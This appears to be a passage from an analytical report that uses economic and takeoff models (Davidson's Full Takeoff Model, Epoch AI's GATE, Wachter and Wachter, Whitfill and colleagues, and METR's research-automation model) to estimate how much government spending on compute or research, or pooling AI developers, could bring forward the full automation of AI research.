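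Completed buildings don't provide compute immediately either. Epoch AI assumes by default that the sites it tracks need 150 days after the roof is finished to install racks, connect the network and start operating.

Because of these delays, the time savings calculated from the formulas do not apply to a milestone reached before the new chips arrive. If AI fully automates AI research within two years, government money committed to new data centres today would have little effect on the date, and money for new chip factories would have none. Pooling works sooner because most of the chips are already running.

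A government has ways to shorten the wait. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, which suggests the usual one to two years is not a physical minimum. Environmental reviews of US projects took an average of about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, and a government could speed them up at little cost. Berg and Ho estimate that their project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average consumption. They think the state could supply it from gas plants companies already plan to open in 2027, and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders first. But Epoch AI says there is little evidence on how much time extra money saves, and it expects lead times to slow the growth of compute regardless.

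A government could also order each increase in investment without waiting for profits from the last one. Companies increase their investment in steps and wait for returns before taking the next, and the wait gets longer as construction slows. Epoch AI estimates that a company following this pattern would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster in about 2035, compared with 2030 at the earlier growth rate. So far, however, the leading companies haven't slowed down. The estimate started from OpenAI's compute growing 2.2x a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page now puts annual growth in compute spending at 3x for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic.

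Even once the chips are running, training methods that work at one scale can fail at a larger one, so developers run a series of intermediate tests before committing to a very large run. Berg and Ho warn that these tests would take time in their project, which would increase training compute by about three orders of magnitude. They suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. Extra testing is hardly a problem for a 1.3x jump, but for a run several hundred times larger than any before it, a few months of testing would cancel a good part of the year that pooling saves.

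### Would a government project be well run?

A project's speed also depends on many small decisions about whom to hire, which research to pursue, how to collect data and when to abandon a failing run. Competing companies make these decisions in different ways, and the best of them is probably better run than a single project would be. A merged project could also be more bureaucratic and try fewer new ideas. Centralising makes most sense if it brings much more compute than any company has, because the extra compute can then outweigh a large loss of efficiency.

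If algorithms improve at half the usual pace, on a logarithmic scale, inside a government project, the earlier growth rates imply that the project loses roughly 0.24 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year compared with the leading company. If it started with 3.5 times that company's compute, from pooling the five developers, it would lose its lead after a little over two years. If it started with only 1.3 times as much, it would lose its lead in about six months. The lead would last somewhat longer in practice, because this estimate leaves out how much extra experiment compute helps research.

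A government that simply funded the existing companies would avoid most of this risk, but it would also give up the gain from pooling.

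## What does the Full Takeoff Model say about a surge in investment?

The idea of wake-up comes from the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023 and researchers at Epoch AI turned into code. In the model, investment in AI grows faster after wake-up but never jumps, so the published results show how a lasting rise in investment growth affects takeoff. Estimating the effect of a one-time jump takes some extra arithmetic, but the model's equations provide most of what is needed.

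### How money becomes automation

According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research each combine capital, human labour and effective compute. Their outputs determine how much capital, compute and automation the world has in the next period.

The *Takeoff speeds report* explains the functions with a simplified version. For software research it is:

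research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

In the Full Takeoff Model, tripling the number of human researchers triples research input if AI has automated none of the research tasks. It multiplies research input by 1.7 if AI has automated half of them, and by only 1.1 if AI has automated 90%. Tripling the effective compute that runs AI researchers has no effect when no tasks are automated and multiplies research input by 2.7 when 90% are. Spending on staff therefore becomes less effective as takeoff proceeds, and spending on compute becomes more effective. In hardware research, capital such as laboratory equipment accounts for 30% of the tasks throughout.

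The full model uses a more general function with a constant elasticity of substitution, in which the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit how much the other tasks add to output. As AI produces more of what it can, each further unit adds less.

In the model, AI automates a task once the largest training run so far has used enough effective compute to produce an AI that can do it, and there is enough compute to run as many copies as it takes to replace the people doing it. Davidson sets the training compute required for 100% of cognitive tasks and the gap between that and the requirement for 20%, and a formula gives the requirements for other percentages. Each tenfold increase in training compute unlocks more tasks than the one before.

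In the model, spending on compute adds to the world's stock of chips. The amount added each year is world output, times the share of output spent on compute, times compute per dollar. The largest training run uses some fraction of the stock.

The feedback loop between AI and AI research starts weakly, so growth at first comes mostly from human investment. If effective compute grows 100% a year and AI does a fraction f of research tasks, AI adds f × 100% to the growth of software research input. Its contribution overtakes that of 25% growth in human research spending only when AI does a quarter of the tasks. For chip production, the threshold is about 45%. Both figures would be somewhat higher with the bottlenecks included.

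### Spending growth after wake-up

Davidson calls his growth rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The rates are continuous, so 97% means spending multiplies by about 2.6 each year, and 22% means it multiplies by about 1.25.

| Input | Growth after wake-up | Range outside which Davidson would be surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 97% at first, later 22% | not given |
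| Worldwide spending on compute | 22% | 10% to 40% |
| Hardware research | 17%, up from about 5% | 8% to 35% |
| Software research | 25%, up from about 20% | 15% to 40% |

The 22% is an average of three rough analogies:

- TSMC's revenue grew 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and 29% a year from 2019 to 2021.
- Munitions output in the countries that fought the Second World War mostly grew between 20% and 45% a year. Davidson marks this down to 20% to 30%, because the chip supply chain is more complicated and nobody can refit an ordinary factory to make leading-edge chips.
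- A chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the number of factories doubled in that time, output would grow 14% to 35% a year.

Spending on the largest run grows faster at first because the run also takes a rising share of the world's chips. That share grows 75% a year until it can't be scaled up further. The 75% figure is particularly uncertain, since another passage in the same draft has the share growing tenfold every two years, or about 110% a year.

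For hardware research, Davidson looked at American defence research, which grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research, which grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. He also looked at Nvidia and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, whose research spending grew 19% and 17% a year between 2016 and 2021. For software, he started from recent growth of 20% in computer vision research and added a little for higher demand.

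Davidson estimates the returns to hardware and software research from past data. Each doubling of cumulative hardware research has doubled compute per dollar about 5.2 times. For software, he uses 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency per doubling of cumulative research. If hardware research grew 17% a year, compute per dollar would eventually grow 88% a year. If software research grew 25% a year, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow 31% a year.

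The model also caps spending on compute at 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion a year. Davidson starts from the 60% of output that goes to wages, reasoning that AI might earn a similar share if it played a similar role, and cuts it heavily to allow for other costs. The cap on hardware research spending is 3% of world output, about $2.5 trillion, which leaves room for some 20 years of growth at 17%. He notes that the model usually reaches full automation before compute spending hits 10%. Raising that cap would therefore barely change the date. The limiting factor is how quickly money turns into chips.

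### The published results

The model's documentation includes a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive labour is 2045, and the median time from AI that could automate 20% of tasks to AI that could automate 100% is 3.6 years. Both medians exclude runs in which full automation comes after 2100.

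Davidson's best-guess run gives 5.0 years for the same interval. A single run with every input at its central value need not match the median of thousands of runs, and leaving out the runs that go past 2100 probably removes many of the slowest takeoffs. Similarly, the year from a single run can easily differ from the 2045 median by several years.

The *Takeoff speeds report* also gives takeoff lengths for other sets of assumptions, with and without AI's own contribution to progress:

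| Scenario | Years from 20% to 100%, with AI automation | Without AI automation |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| Medium timelines, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Long timelines, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 |
| Medium timelines, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Medium timelines, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 |

Davidson estimates that AI automation speeds up the crossing by about 2.5 times. In the medium best-guess run, effective compute grows by four orders of magnitude in five years, an average of 0.8 a year. At that pace, a tenfold jump in compute would save about fifteen months. It would save more time early in the takeoff, when progress is slower than average, and less near the end.

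### Investment compared with the other inputs

Among the model's important and uncertain inputs, Davidson ranks the training requirement for full automation first and the effective compute gap second. His best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, but one or eight wouldn't surprise him. Lowering his median training requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP raises his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year from about 25% to about 40%.

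The table below uses the growth rates above to put investment on the same scale. It is an original calculation with a simplified version of the model, which leaves out AI's contribution, keeps growth in compute per dollar at its recent 25% a year, and lets the largest training run grow tenfold by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Effective compute then grows 153% a year while that share is rising and 78% a year afterwards.

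| Assumption | Range | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | | 8.9 |
| Growth in worldwide compute spending | 10% to 40% | 10.5 to 7.2 |
| Growth in software research spending | 15% to 40% | 10.5 to 7.1 |
| Effective compute gap | 1 to 8 orders of magnitude | 1.5 to 20.7 |

Varying spending growth across Davidson's full range changes the length of takeoff by a little over three years, compared with 19 years for varying the gap across its full range.

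The date of wake-up matters even less. Effective compute grows by about 0.36 orders of magnitude a year in Ajeya Cotra's projections, which have no wake-up, and by 0.66 just after wake-up in Davidson's model. Moving wake-up a year earlier therefore adds about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which brings full automation forward by about five months, provided the largest run can still take a larger share of chips when AI reaches the milestone. By comparison, raising the requirement from 10^31 to 10^36 delays full automation by seven to fifteen years.

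In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft agrees that the gap is probably the most important input, and thinks Davidson may have set it too low. The reviewer argues that several of Davidson's estimates are lower bounds, so he should take the largest instead of averaging them. The reviewer also objects to Davidson testing sensitivity by varying one input and leaving the others at their defaults, which can mislead if an input matters more in some settings than in others.

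In the stripped-down model, extra investment likewise shortens takeoff most when takeoff would otherwise be slow. Raising growth in compute spending from 10% to 40% shortens takeoff by less than four months with a gap of one order of magnitude, by 3.3 years with a gap of four, and by 7.6 years with a gap of eight.

Two of the reviewer's other objections would make compute more valuable than it is in Davidson's results:

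- The model simply multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency, although better algorithms may gain more from scale. On the reviewer's figures, ten times the compute for a Transformer is worth about fifteen times the compute for an LSTM.
- The default settings switch off the possibility of making up for a smaller training run by using more compute when the AI runs. The reviewer wants it switched on, because the results are so sensitive to it. With it on, a government that bought chips could automate research earlier without a larger training run.

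### What newer inputs give

AI progress since 2022 has been much faster than Davidson expected it to be even after wake-up. The table compares his rates with recent ones from Epoch AI and a fairly cautious estimate of 3x a year for algorithms.

| Component | Davidson, just after wake-up | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 2.6x a year | 3.5x a year |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3x | 1.5x |
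| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.4x | 3x |
| Effective compute | 4.6x | about 15x |

Spending on the largest training runs is already growing faster than the rate Davidson's model assumes after wake-up, so wake-up has in effect happened for that input. The biggest difference is in algorithms.

A tenfold jump in compute immediately saves a year and a half at Davidson's initial growth rates, compared with ten months at recent rates. At his later rates, once the largest training run can no longer take a larger share of chips, it saves about three years.

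Newer inputs also bring Davidson's milestones much closer. The dates here are an original projection, not a new run of the model. If algorithms have improved 3x a year since mid-2020, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms when Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If effective compute keeps growing 15x a year from there, the largest run passes his 20% level (10^32) around the end of 2027 and his 100% level (10^36) in mid-2031. If physical compute grows only 2.5x a year, the dates are late 2028 and mid-2033. Takeoff lasts 3.4 years in the fast case and 4.6 in the slow one, not counting any speedup from AI.

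These dates are more than a decade earlier than the documentation's median of 2045. Most of the gap comes from the growth rates. The thresholds are still guesses, and if full automation needs 10^38 FLOP, it happens about 1.7 years later in the fast case and 2.3 years later in the slow one.

### The missing jump

In the Full Takeoff Model, annual spending on hardware research grows faster after wake-up but doesn't jump. Davidson worries that this makes his model too conservative, because spending might also rise all at once.

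Progress in chips depends on cumulative spending, which responds slowly when annual spending starts to grow faster but immediately when annual spending jumps. When annual spending has grown 5% a year for a long time, each year's spending adds about 5% to the cumulative total. If annual spending then suddenly triples, the total immediately starts growing about 15% a year.

The table works this through. The figures are original calculations and show how fast cumulative hardware research grows under each policy.

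| Years since the change | Budget growth rises from 5% to 17% | Budget triples, then grows 5% | Budget triples, then grows 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 16.6% |
| 17 | 15.0% | 7.0% | 16.9% |

Tripling the budget immediately raises the growth rate of cumulative spending, while faster budget growth alone takes 17 years to raise it to the same level. The effect of tripling fades as cumulative spending catches up with the larger budget. A jump in the budget followed by faster growth removes nearly all of the delay.

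If each doubling of cumulative research doubles compute per dollar 5.2 times, chips would provide 3.7 times as much compute per dollar after five years on the old budget path, 5.6 times as much with faster budget growth, and 25 times as much with a tripled budget that then grew 5% a year. Tripling the roughly $80 billion that the model has for hardware research in 2022 would cost an extra $160 billion a year. An Apollo-sized programme would cost more than that, but would multiply the big technology companies' spending on compute by only about 1.3.

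The 25 is too high, for three reasons.

First, duplicated research reduces the effect of a sudden rise in spending. Davidson's appendix shows that the parallel-research exponent λ does not affect his forecast when spending grows steadily, because a lower λ implies a higher estimate of the returns. It does affect the forecast when spending jumps. At λ = 0.5, tripling the budget multiplies effective research input by only 1.7, and chips are about 9 times as good after five years.

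In the model, returns also fall steadily as chips improve, reaching zero at the physical limit. If that limit is 10^25 FLOP per dollar, each tenfold improvement lowers returns by about 0.7 from their starting value of 5.2.

The largest problem is finding enough skilled people. Davidson's figures count real inputs, such as researchers and equipment, and leave out higher pay for the same staff. He would be surprised if hardware research grew faster than 35% a year. Even at that rate it would take three years to triple, and at 17% it would take six and a half. A government that tripled the budget overnight would at first mostly raise the salaries of existing experts. Better chip designs also have to be manufactured before anybody can train on them, so the extra spending would do little to help reach a milestone two or three years away.

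Software research has a shorter lag. Its inputs have been growing about 20% a year, so each year's research is already a fifth of the total. Tripling annual research would raise the total's growth rate from 20% to 60% at once, but the rate would fall back to about 26% after five years. In the long run, algorithms would be about four times as efficient as they would have been otherwise. Developers can use a better algorithm on existing chips immediately, so software research is the faster way to reach a near-term milestone if enough researchers are available.

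Davidson thinks supply would have limited a jump in spending on chips. Nobody could have bought $100 billion of AI chips in 2022, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $10 billion a year. The model therefore counts chips and ignores any rise in their price, so a budget increase that only raised prices would have no effect in the model.

### Spending that follows a rule

The model's spending rule doesn't compare costs with returns. Davidson defends it by pointing to how large the returns could be. If AI did 20% of cognitive tasks and workers moved to the other 80%, there would be 25% more labour on each remaining task, and world output would rise by roughly $20 trillion a year. Annual spending on hardware research is a tiny fraction of that. He also argues that anyone about to spend $1 trillion on a training run should be willing to spend $500 billion on research that doubles compute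 per dollar.

This shows that investment would be worthwhile for the world as a whole, but not that the companies paying for it would get their money back. When a commenter on the draft asked about profit incentives, Davidson accepted that leaving them out was a significant weakness. He replied that AI companies might fail to capture the value they create, and might be unable to raise much more than, say, $5 billion for a training run even after many people had recognised AI's potential. Takeoff would then be slower than in his results.

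The criticism is weaker for a state-driven programme, which a fixed path of extra spending describes reasonably well. But the rule also fixes how much companies invest, so in the model a government's money adds to theirs. Companies cannot cut their own investment in response, or raise it because better AI has made it more profitable. Epoch AI's *GATE* instead models investment as a choice.

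## What changes when the model itself chooses how much to invest?

In *GATE*, the amount the world invests in AI depends on what the investment is worth. One imaginary planner runs the world economy, with no separate companies or governments. The planner knows how AI will develop and decides each year how much output people consume and how much goes into AI. With complete markets, competitive companies would make the same choices as the planner, except on research whose benefits spill over to others.

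The planner tries to make the value of all future consumption as large as possible:

maximise the sum over time of e^(−(β − p)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person and p is population growth, 0.25% a year. β is the discount rate, 5% a year, so a benefit next year counts about 95% as much as the same benefit today. η, set at 1.45, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

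The planner divides each year's output among five uses: consumption, compute, hardware research, software research, and other capital such as factories. The planner also divides compute between training AI and running it. Increasing effective compute automates more tasks and allows more copies of the AI that does them to run. Output rises, and the planner has more to invest the following year.

### What compute and research buy in the model

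AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. This share begins to rise when effective training compute reaches about 10^30.5 FLOP, and it reaches 100% at 10^36.5 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute between those points adds about 15 percentage points, so going from 20% to 100% takes about 5.3 orders of magnitude, compared with four in Davidson's best guess.

At the default settings, using more computation per task when the AI runs can automate tasks that would otherwise need a training run about 300 times larger. Even so, the share of automated tasks doesn't rise until training compute reaches about 10^28, more than 100 times the model's starting point, so a planner who spends heavily in the first year gets almost nothing back for some time.

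Extra money for research has less effect than the effect of extra money for compute would suggest. In *GATE*, λ is 0.4 for researchers but only 0.14 for dollars, because the model assumes that extra money raises research labour much less than proportionally. Multiplying the software research budget by ten therefore makes algorithmic progress only about 1.4 times as fast at first, not 2.5 times. But that budget starts at just $5 billion a year, compared with $200 billion for compute, so multiplying it by ten would cost far less than multiplying the compute budget by ten. The $5 billion covers only the pay of about 50,000 researchers, not experiment compute.

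### Why a sudden jump is expensive

The model charges more for compute when the world buys it quickly. The cost of adding new compute is:

cost = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1]

Q is the existing stock of compute, and H is how much compute a dollar buys at the ordinary price. The variable x is the new compute added per year as a share of the stock. By default, a is two years, roughly the time it takes to build a new chip factory, and χ is 4.

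New compute costs about 1.3 times the ordinary price if buyers add 10% of the stock a year, 3.75 times if they add 50%, and ten times if they add 100%. Other capital costs only 1.5 times the ordinary price when buyers add 100% of its stock in a year.

The table shows the cost of quadrupling a $100 billion stock of compute. At the ordinary price, the extra compute would cost $300 billion. These are original calculations from the formula, and they leave out depreciation and better chips.

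| Time taken to quadruple the stock | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | $5.5 trillion |
| 2 years | $1.7 trillion |
| 3 years | $1.0 trillion |
| 4 years | $0.8 trillion |

A planner who wants four times the compute therefore saves most of the money by waiting a couple of years.

Suppose spending suddenly rises tenfold and stays on the higher path, while the stock normally grows 2.5x a year and 30% of it wears out each year. The table gives the size of the stock relative to its old path, again from original calculations using the same formula.

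| Years since the jump | With adjustment costs | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6x | 7.3x |
| 2 | 4.4x | 9.2x |
| 3 | 6.0x | 9.8x |
| 5 | 8.1x | 10.0x |

Adjustment costs spread the jump over several years without reducing its eventual size. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a milestone that AI reaches one year after the jump arrives about six months earlier instead of twelve. A rise in spending of a third, about what an Apollo-sized programme would add to the big technology companies' 2026 plans, raises the stock by about 10% after one year and 18% after two.

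The default costs are probably too steep. At growth of 2.5x a year, the formula makes new compute 14 times as expensive as the ordinary price. The model bases the ordinary price on what the H100 sold for while the industry was growing very fast, and GPU rental prices had risen only about 30% by May 2026. The price of the H100 may already include some of the premium, but hardly all of it. The premium also varies a lot across the permitted settings of χ. Adding 100% of the stock in a year costs 4.3 times the ordinary price at a χ of 3 and 24 times at a χ of 5.

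### The investment the model calls optimal

Despite these costs, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI at the default settings, or nearly $20 trillion a year. In its summary of results for *GATE*, Epoch AI reports that investment in compute can exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level when the model came out. In a later essay, Epoch AI puts the optimal figure for 2025 at $25 trillion and compares it with the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Actual spending has grown a great deal since, and Epoch AI now describes AI capital expenditure as approaching $1 trillion a year, but the optimum is still at least 20 times higher.

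The published results for automation and growth are less precise. Even with modest returns to research, the world builds enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, the economy grows 6% to 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times its historical rate of about 3%. Epoch AI does not give a date for full automation at the default settings, or the time from 20% to 100% automation, so its results can't be compared directly with Davidson's five years.

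Epoch AI doesn't treat these numbers as forecasts. In its summary, it calls the immediate 20% unrealistic and notes that the model assumes AI can replace people at every task without extra equipment such as robots. In the model's documentation, it describes the numerical results as much less reliable than the qualitative ones, partly because the software that searches for the best plan can make errors.

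The planner gives up a fifth of output today partly because it knows from the start that enough compute will automate every task, which makes investing in a vastly larger economy look safe. No actual investor knows this. In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI calls the $25 trillion result dubious and argues that uncertainty about returns prevents spending on that scale.

### What a state-driven jump would do

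If total investment is already at the planner's optimum, a government programme can't improve on it. Companies could cut their own spending by the same amount, and the date of automation would stay the same. If the government forced the total above the optimum, automation would come sooner, but people would give up more consumption than the earlier date was worth to them. It would also come only slightly sooner, because expanding quickly is very expensive.

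State money is useful if companies invest less than the planner would. A government could close very little of that gap in *GATE*, even though the gap's size seems to make a strong case for state spending. If companies spend $1 trillion a year and the optimum is $20 trillion, an Apollo-sized programme of $244 billion would close about 1% of the gap, and a $1.5 trillion programme would close about 8%.

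There are three common reasons to expect underinvestment, and the model includes two of them as optional settings.

#### Spillovers from research

A company that pays for research captures only part of the benefit, because competitors copy its ideas. The model represents this with an "R&D wedge" set at 8 by default, so the planner treats each research dollar as worth an eighth of a dollar. Because λ is so low, this cuts the efficiency growth the planner expects by only about a quarter. The planner invests less in research as a result, and hardware and algorithms improve more slowly.

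The wedge applies only to research. Spillovers therefore support subsidies for research more than government purchases of chips.

#### Uncertainty

The other setting makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever automate everything. The planner considers five possible curves by default, which all look the same at first. Automation reaches 100% on one of them and stalls at a lower level on the rest. The planner rules out a curve only after a training run goes past the point where automation on that curve would have stalled. According to *GATE*, this uncertainty leads to smaller and later investment.

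A government could fund a large training run that would show earlier whether automation continues. Good results would encourage companies to invest more, an effect that the time-saved formulas leave out.

Uncertainty doesn't narrow the gap much, though. In its report on its 2025 work, Epoch AI says the model's planner can still invest more than a fifth of yearly output in AI when it doesn't know how much of the economy AI can automate.

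#### Limited finance

A company may want to invest but be unable to borrow enough, or lenders may demand a high return. The model has no lenders, interest rates or debt, so it cannot be used to estimate the effect of cheaper state money.

### The missing run

Neither the paper nor the summary of results reports how much either setting changes the dates. The paper also gives no dates for the experiments it suggests users run in the online version, such as taxing hardware, capping training runs, changing the R&D wedge, or making adjustment costs steeper or flatter. None of the published runs isolates the effect of a spending jump.

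Changing the starting level of compute investment, which users can set between $50 billion and $800 billion, would not simulate a sudden rise in state spending, because the planner chooses spending from that point on.

A proper test would replace the planner's choices with fixed spending. One run would follow actual investment, perhaps $1 trillion a year growing at its recent rate. Another would multiply spending on compute by some factor k in a given year and change nothing else. Comparing the two runs would show how much the extra spending changes the date of full automation and the time from 20% to 100% automation. Repeating both runs at different values of χ would show how much adjustment costs alter that effect.

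Running an outside spending path through the model should be fairly easy, because the software already does something similar. When the R&D wedge is on, it works out a plan using the planner's mistaken beliefs about research, then runs that plan through the true equations without letting the planner revise it. An outside spending path could take the place of that plan in the second step.

### What the reviewers said

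In a report published by Epoch AI, a referee asks for the model to include taxes and subsidies that move investment away from the level the planner would choose. The referee thinks these could have large effects on timelines. They would also be easy to add and useful for policy.

The referee also questions whether research is underfunded. When the winner takes most of a market, companies may overinvest early to secure a monopoly. They also ignore the harms AI might do to everyone else, such as making dangerous weapons easier to obtain. If those harms are large enough, slower development could be better for society, and state money that speeds it up would be a mistake.

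Two further criticisms affect the size of the results. The paper doesn't explain its choice of adjustment costs, and it fixes how well AI and human work complement each other, although that relationship will probably change as AI improves. Another reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks the model shows better than earlier ones how AI earns money through automation and how that money pays for more chip factories. He spent about three hours on his review and skimmed some parts.

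The paper notes that a planner can't represent competition between AI developers, and it leaves a version with markets to later work. It also notes that adding more chips may not help with very large training runs, because some steps have to happen one after another. It cites an estimate that this bottleneck could become severe somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP, which is about where automation starts to rise in the model. A government that bought a huge cluster could run into it.

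The planner in the model invests vast sums, but Epoch AI argues that adding bottlenecks until the results look normal risks forcing the model to produce the desired answer. Its researchers concluded that they had underestimated how much the world might be underinvesting.

### What companies' own spending implies

Another approach starts from what companies spend and works back to what they must expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, does this for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. These companies spent a total of $155 billion on capital in 2022. Wachter and Wachter estimate their total for 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, partly from forecasts.

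They assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year, so $155 billion a year was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. In their model, companies want a stock of capital proportional to how productive it is. If productivity rises by some factor, they expand the stock by that factor and then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years. The spending therefore implies a factor of:

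(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The 0.75 is the share of the old stock that survives the first year, and the 1.75 is the new stock plus three years of replacement. The investments lose money if AI makes this capital less than about 2.7 times as productive.

Wachter and Wachter then suppose that the same jump in productivity has a 50% chance of happening again in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
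|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | $1.2 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | $3.2 trillion |

Even with two further jumps, investment settles at about a sixth of what the planner in *GATE* spends immediately. So either companies expect much less from AI than the planner does, or something stops them from acting on their expectations.

The spending data can't show whether companies are investing too much or too little. Wachter and Wachter point out that managers may be too optimistic, as telecoms companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each company may also build as if it will win the market, although they can't all win. But cautious managers may invest too little, and companies with market power may hold back to protect their profits.

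The paper's model gives a rough value for cheap state finance. Companies stop investing when another dollar of AI capital earns just enough to cover a 15% return and 25% depreciation, or 40% a year. A government that accepted the 5% return the paper assumes for ordinary capital would need only 30%. With the same expectations about AI, it would want about 1.5 times as much AI capital as the companies do. If compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x, the formulas for time saved give a gain of two to three months. A government that expected twice the productivity would want twice the capital, which would save three to five months. Both estimates are original calculations and assume that the extra capital is already in place.

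Wachter and Wachter also found that the usual formula for adjustment costs doesn't fit the data. After a single improvement in technology, it predicts a burst of spending that then slows. Actual spending has accelerated, growing by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, with 98% forecast for 2026. The planner's immediate jump to a fifth of world output looks even less like what companies have done. For the years from 2029, Wachter and Wachter use a simpler rule, in which companies each year close a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want. A government programme that followed the same rule would be 70% complete after three years.

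## How sensitive are models fitted to recent AI progress to the supply of compute?

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* start from an estimate of the compute needed to train an AI that can do everything. Newer models start from how fast AI has been improving. Several extrapolate the trend in time horizons to estimate when it will reach a level that implies full automation.

Recent data also change the older models' forecasts considerably. Davidson's model, with his own settings, originally forecast that AI able to do almost everything would arrive in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that newer figures for compute and algorithms bring that model's median date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that *GATE*'s median settings give 2034.

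Three of the models fitted to recent AI progress have a separate input for compute: Whitfill and colleagues' model, Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model for METR, and the AI Futures Model. In all three, the supply of compute follows a path set outside the model. The published experiments slow the growth of compute, and none adds a sudden jump.

### Task horizons and the growth of compute

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve through research whose only input is experiment compute. If 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by γ percent, then:

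growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Algorithmic efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as experiment compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute, this becomes:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. It grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon of OpenAI's models, so γ × (1 + r) is close to 1. At the long-run pace of one horizon doubling every seven months, both grew about 3.3x a year. Because both grew exponentially, γ must have been roughly constant, which lets the model convert slower compute growth into slower horizon growth.

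Their test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families broadly supports a constant γ. Across 30 data points, a single slope of 0.454 explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, and 95% after the correction for Llama's fixed training text. However, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. The test also covers only half of the theory, because algorithms don't change within a family. It shows how the horizon responds to training compute, but not how research responds to experiment compute.

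The paper doesn't calculate the effect of a sudden jump in compute, but its equations imply one. A tenfold rise immediately multiplies the horizon by 2.8. Once algorithms have caught up, the multiple is roughly 8 to 10, or about 4 if human researchers supply two thirds of the research input and their number stays the same. These multiples amount to between two and just over three doublings. The jump saves less time if the horizon is already growing faster. It is worth 14 to 23 months of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 8 to 13 months if it doubles every four.

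### Reading a slowdown in reverse

In Whitfill and colleagues' forecasts, OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute growth delays AI's ability to complete month-long tasks by four years at 50% reliability and by seven years at 80%, assuming that compute growth after 2030 stays at its 2029 to 2030 rate. The tasks AI can complete at 80% reliability are shorter than those it can complete at 50%, so more of the progress to month-long tasks has to happen after compute growth slows. The delay is longer for longer tasks for the same reason.

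Since growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute, the model also applies when compute grows faster. But speeding growth up by a given factor saves less time than slowing it by the same factor adds. If a milestone is four years away, halving the growth rate of compute on a logarithmic scale delays it by four years, while doubling the rate brings it forward by two. So the seven-year delay is a poor guide to how much time a government could save by speeding growth up.

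The effect of a jump in compute is harder to read off, because a jump changes the level of compute but not its growth rate. It can be estimated from how far compute falls behind the old trend. If growth slows at the start of 2028, a delay from 2029 to 2033 implies that compute then grows around 1.4x a year, about a quarter of its earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. By mid-2029, OpenAI would have roughly a quarter to a third of the compute that the old trend would have given it. Tripling or quadrupling its compute at that point would cancel most of the four-year delay. This is an original estimate, and it is rough because it relies on dates given only to the year.

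The four-year delay is probably an overestimate, because the forecast assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does. In Jones's equation it slows gradually, because researchers in 2028 still have all the experiment compute they had built up and keep improving algorithms at close to the old pace until ideas become harder to find. With r at 1 and λ between 0.5 and 1, allowing for this cuts the delay to about two years, on the same assumptions about dates.

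Their web app converts a path for compute, in FLOP or 2025 dollars, into a path for the time horizon, so anyone can use it to test a jump. The underlying equation has no lag in this direction either, so the jump would have its full eventual modelled effect on the first day.

The model also leaves out AI's help with AI research, which Kwa's model includes. Whitfill and colleagues say that the model holds only while compute is the main limit on research, or until a software intelligence explosion begins.

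### An eight-parameter model of research automation

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, software efficiency S grows according to:

growth rate of S ∝ (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI does half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when it does 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. Kwa assumes that AI finishes its tasks much faster than people finish theirs, so AI never slows research down in this model. The share f follows Kwa's S-shaped curve, with C × S as effective compute.

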